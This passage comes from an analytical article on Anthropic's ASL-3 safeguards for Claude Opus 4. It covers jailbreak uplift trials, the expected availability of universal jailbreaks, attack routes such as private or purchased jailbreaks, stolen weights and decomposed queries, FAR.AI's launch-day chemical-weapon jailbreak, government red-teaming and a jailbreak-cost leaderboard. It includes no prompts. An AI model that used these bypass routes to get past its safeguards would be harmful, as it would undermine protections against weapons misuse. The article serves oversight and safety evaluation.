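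The eight people with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had seriously degraded the model's abilities, but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do this.

With eight people per group, the trial could reliably detect only large differences. By the usual statistical standards, a comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed moderate help from the jailbreak. The comparison with the helpful-only group is more informative, because even with so few people it showed a clear gap between using this jailbreak and having no safeguards.

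Technical problems make the result a little harder to interpret. The jailbreak group had trouble getting access at first, so Anthropic gave it three days instead of two. The extra day should have helped the group, but the disruption may have hurt its performance. Anthropic did confirm that the group could use the tool to get relevant answers.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic considered the main threat to be a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It expected one to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days.

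Anthropic showed no calculation for this judgement. It argued that such jailbreaks were hard to find, and that few people had a reason to look for them because the classifiers blocked so few uses. It also expected to notice them through the bounty and its outside searches, and to fix them quickly.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly is crucial. A limit of 73 days would allow about seven jailbreaks a year if each stayed available for ten days, but only two if each lasted a month. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public, which was better than it had forecast. But the ones it had learned of privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

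The average also doesn't show how the days are distributed. Someone who needs help for months would struggle if access came in short periods and the jailbreak kept changing. A single period of 36 days would be much more useful to them, although it would count as only 1 day in 10 over a year. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if attackers need sustained access and fixes keep each period of access short.

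It offers very little protection against someone who needs only one session, because that person can wait for a working jailbreak. If a jailbreak were available on a random 10% of days, the chance of at least one such day in a month would be about 96%. In practice, those days would probably cluster together, so the wait could be longer, but waiting would still work. The main remaining protection would be that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, and the 24-person trial showed this for only one jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that it had less assurance in this case but maintained that the safeguards still reduced the risk significantly.

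The RSP also requires Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remains acceptable. The estimate is the closest the public report comes to a numerical limit, but Anthropic presented it as an expectation. Anthropic said it would "consider costly remediations" if jailbreaks proved far more common than expected. It committed to an investigation and corrective action within 30 days if a change materially weakened its argument, but described the specific responses it listed as examples, not commitments.

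### Other routes to the model

Anthropic considered six other routes and judged them all unlikely, without giving probabilities. One was that an attacker might find a jailbreak and keep it private, but the attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and others did. This assumes that other people would discover the same weakness and that Anthropic would hear about it. By February 2026, Anthropic called this route "plausible". It then relied more on two findings: testers had found only a small number of universal jailbreaks, and many of those exploited overlapping weaknesses.

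An attacker might also buy a jailbreak. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the seller would have to keep it from anyone who might report it for the bounty, and the buyer would risk detection. Someone could instead abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model's weights or use a stolen copy that someone else had made widely available. Anthropic relied on its vetting of customers and its security controls to guard against these routes.

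The last route was to ask questions that seemed harmless but together helped with a weapon. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts, but it published no separate test of how well they did so.

None of the seven routes covered the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms those contractors used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

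## Did outside observers think the safeguards adequate?

Several close observers of Anthropic supported its decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 and rated its protections against misuse above its rivals'. They were less convinced that Anthropic had shown the protections were adequate. Specialist testers repeatedly got past the safeguards, although the first successes involved chemical weapons, which the classifiers didn't cover. Critics also objected that Anthropic wrote its own rules, loosened one of them eight days before the launch and then judged whether it had complied.

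### The decision to apply ASL-3

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI releases, praised Anthropic for acting on a danger it could not rule out. He argued that a company that doesn't know how much risk it faces should assume the risk is real until it learns otherwise. He thought Anthropic would probably find that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 yet and return it to ASL-2. He did not think this would be embarrassing, because a company that never applies more security than it needs is almost certainly applying too little.

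Others thought Anthropic had been too lenient. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-3 even for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, since models already did much better than virology experts on some of the best available tests. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a comparison of four companies' safeguards on the blog AI Lab Watch, similarly argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all declared their previous generation of models free of dangerous biological abilities without showing that this was true.

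Later research supports Anthropic's precaution. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley compared novices who used language models, including Opus 4, with novices who had only the internet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that the first group was 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of biosecurity tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. The figure pools models from three companies, so it doesn't show the effect of Opus 4 alone, and answering questions accurately is much easier than building a working weapon. Still, such a result would have made it hard to declare these models safe without extra protections.

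### The launch-day jailbreaks

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Ian McKenzie of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, got past the model's protections and obtained detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, according to *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025). The test took about six hours. A jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny also reported bypassing the chemical weapons protections that day.

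The classifiers covered only biological weapons at the time, so neither result shows that they failed. FAR.AI later accepted this. A member of its team said they had missed a footnote limiting the claim to biology, while the rest of the announcement referred to CBRN weapons in general. The earliest archived copies of the announcement already include the limit, so Anthropic does not seem to have added it in response to the attacks.

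Limiting the safeguards to biology does not resolve every objection, because the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical weapons. Anthropic left these out because it considered biological weapons by far the greater risk, which is plausible because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person. But Anthropic had run no chemical evaluations of its own, so outsiders could not check how much Opus 4 would help a novice with chemical weapons. A specialist needed only six hours to get that help from the model, however significant it was.

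FAR.AI's later work matters more for judging the classifiers. The team found a way past them for biology too and reported it to Anthropic, which fixed it. Finding it took roughly 40 person-hours, close to the roughly 50 hours it took to succeed in Anthropic's public challenge, which tested a different system. The method worked in a range of subjects. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI described the weaknesses it had found in Opus 4's safeguards as critical.

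Observers disagreed about how much protection comes from making a model harder to jailbreak. One critic thought that almost any model could be jailbroken in about 10 hours. He argued that this was a tiny part of the time needed to build a biological weapon, so it would only slightly inconvenience anyone serious. He also questioned Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who can find jailbreaks and wants one particular weapon doesn't need a method that works on everything else. Others could counter that searching for a jailbreak means sending many suspicious prompts, which gives Anthropic a chance to notice. That argument depends on monitoring, which Anthropic later gave less priority.

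The critic's case is strongest when the attackers are skilled at jailbreaking. FAR.AI's staff jailbreak models professionally, and a novice could not expect to match them. A novice would have to find someone else's jailbreak, which was the situation Anthropic had designed its safeguards around. A jailbreak that took forty hours of expert work is therefore compatible with Anthropic's argument about novices, but requiring that much work is poor protection against a group that includes one capable jailbreaker.

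### Tests by governments and independent researchers

Two government bodies had much better access than FAR.AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Opus 4 and its update, Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two bodies found weaknesses before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards, because a patch would not have fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic was still using another to improve its defences when it published the account that September.

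Anthropic gave the government testers unprotected versions of the models, documents describing the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. The testers' success proves that universal jailbreaks existed, but not that a novice could have found one. Their results are also difficult to compare with those of the earlier challenge, because Anthropic gave no figures for the hours spent or for how useful the resulting answers were.

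AISI has had similar success against other companies' models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's roughly 100 employees, who include weapons inspectors and public health researchers, have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. This does not show how much harder Anthropic's safeguards were to beat than other companies'.

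AI Lab Watch, which compared companies, judged that Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that its safeguards against misuse were "pretty robust", but not a complete case for safety. It was harsher on Google DeepMind, which had disclosed almost nothing about its classifiers, and on xAI, whose claims it called dubious. It based these judgements on what the companies had published, so they reflect how much each company disclosed as well as how strong its safeguards were.

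A year later, FAR.AI measured the difference directly in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested.

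This is the best independent evidence that Anthropic's approach can work, and it comes from FAR.AI, the group that had embarrassed the company at launch. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the interviewer introduced him as relatively optimistic, partly because of how well Anthropic and OpenAI now handled CBRN risks.

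The result applies to Fable 5, though, which came out a year after Opus 4 with stricter filters. FAR.AI also warned that it was "not a certificate of safety". Its headline figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and real expertise produced ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The low prices for Gemini and Grok limit what Anthropic's safeguards can achieve, because someone Claude refuses can try a weaker model.

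### The change to the security standard

The classifiers can't protect a stolen model, so Greenblatt objected when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

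Greenblatt was not sure the change was minor. The new category included any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase Anthropic did not explain. If it meant everyone who could work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, the category might include a large share of the technical staff. Outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so if many employees could steal the weights, criminals probably could too, and ASL-3 is supposed to protect against criminals.

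Anthropic argued that theft accounts for little of the risk from amateurs seeking CBRN weapons. Greenblatt replied that other people would steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread to amateurs. His argument is sound, but how much it matters depends on how long a stolen model stays more capable than models anyone can download.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before the amendment, since it would have had little reason to change a standard its controls already met. The RSP required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it, even before release. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or made the decision about Opus 4 only after the amendment. His main complaint was that outsiders could not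 tell which explanation was true. He wanted outside visibility, audits and public risk assessments as a bare minimum before anyone relied on such policies.

Greenblatt did not think the immediate danger was very large. He guessed that models of that generation, with no protections, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, and he did not consider a temporary weakness in Opus 4's security a big deal. He also thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections, and that the protections they had were much worse. Mowshowitz largely agreed with him about the amendment and called its timing dangerously bad form.

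The argument continued over the cloud companies that run Claude. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* contended that "insiders" means people who work at Anthropic, so the standard must still cover staff at Amazon and Google. One Anthropic employee answered that this threat was out of scope and that the May amendment made this clear. Another, who said he did not know all the details, believed that the company was highly protected against partners' staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. These answers leave the limits of the standard uncertain, which was Greenblatt's original objection.

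Holden Karnofsky, who advises on the RSP at Anthropic, later gave the critics some support. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the ASL-3 security work had been a mixture of success and failure. It had helped the company build up its security staff, but there had been confusion about exactly what the standard was meant to achieve.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, accused Anthropic of dropping a different commitment. In its first RSP, from September 2023, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. That meant setting out both the dangerous abilities and the "warning sign" tests for them before training an ASL-3 model. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had set out the abilities but not the tests.

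An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is true, and the company had tested Opus 4 against the relevant threshold, CBRN-4. But the policy left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update and did not contain the tests promised in 2023.

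Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped the original commitment, as the company's own changelog acknowledged. This probably had little practical effect on Opus 4, because the model appeared to be far from the ASL-4 threshold. The larger issue was how far to trust a commitment that the company could withdraw. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, noting that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete noted that the Trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

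### What became of the provisional decision

Anthropic appears never to have published a final finding on whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Its public history of the policy, last updated in May 2026, records neither a return to ASL-2 nor confirmation that the model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, after more than nine months and a well-funded randomised trial whose results had yet to appear.

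The downgrade Mowshowitz expected did not happen, and ASL-3 became normal for Anthropic's leading models, including Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, Mowshowitz thought ASL-3 was still the right level for it. However, he warned in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that Anthropic's process for choosing the level was breaking down and was not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5.

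Karnofsky thought the long uncertainty exposed a flaw in the original idea behind such policies. Their designers had imagined that a model would visibly cross a threshold, late enough for the evidence to persuade governments and early enough to prevent serious harm. Instead, it was unclear whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it remained unclear for its successors.

### The rewritten policy

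The 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed Anthropic to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic instead publishes safety roadmaps with detailed goals and Risk Reports that assess the risk from all its deployed models.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out Anthropic's two main reasons for revising its policy. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

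The second reason also affects how much praise the Opus 4 decision deserves. Declaring that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 caused relatively little disruption, because Anthropic had been building the safeguards for months and could release the model on time. ASL-4 would have been far more disruptive. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers within about two years except by pausing development or doing something with a similar effect, and he did not think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own. The Opus 4 decision showed that Anthropic would take a precaution it could manage, but the company changed the policy when it thought the required precaution would set it back too far.

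Mowshowitz had called the 2025 decision a test that Anthropic passed, but he was much more critical this time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including its promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky responded to such criticism by saying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

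He considered the classifiers one of the old policy's better results. He thought Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the RSP, because the work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. He called this a "partial success story" and was unsure whether it had been worth the effort.

The later documents also treat chemical weapons differently. Karnofsky said the safeguards target the harm of helping novices produce chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic seems to have expanded its scope beyond biology by then. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also groups the two together, and assesses known weapons separately from novel ones. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

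Version 3.2, from April 2026, partly met Greenblatt's request for outside scrutiny. It allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic selects.
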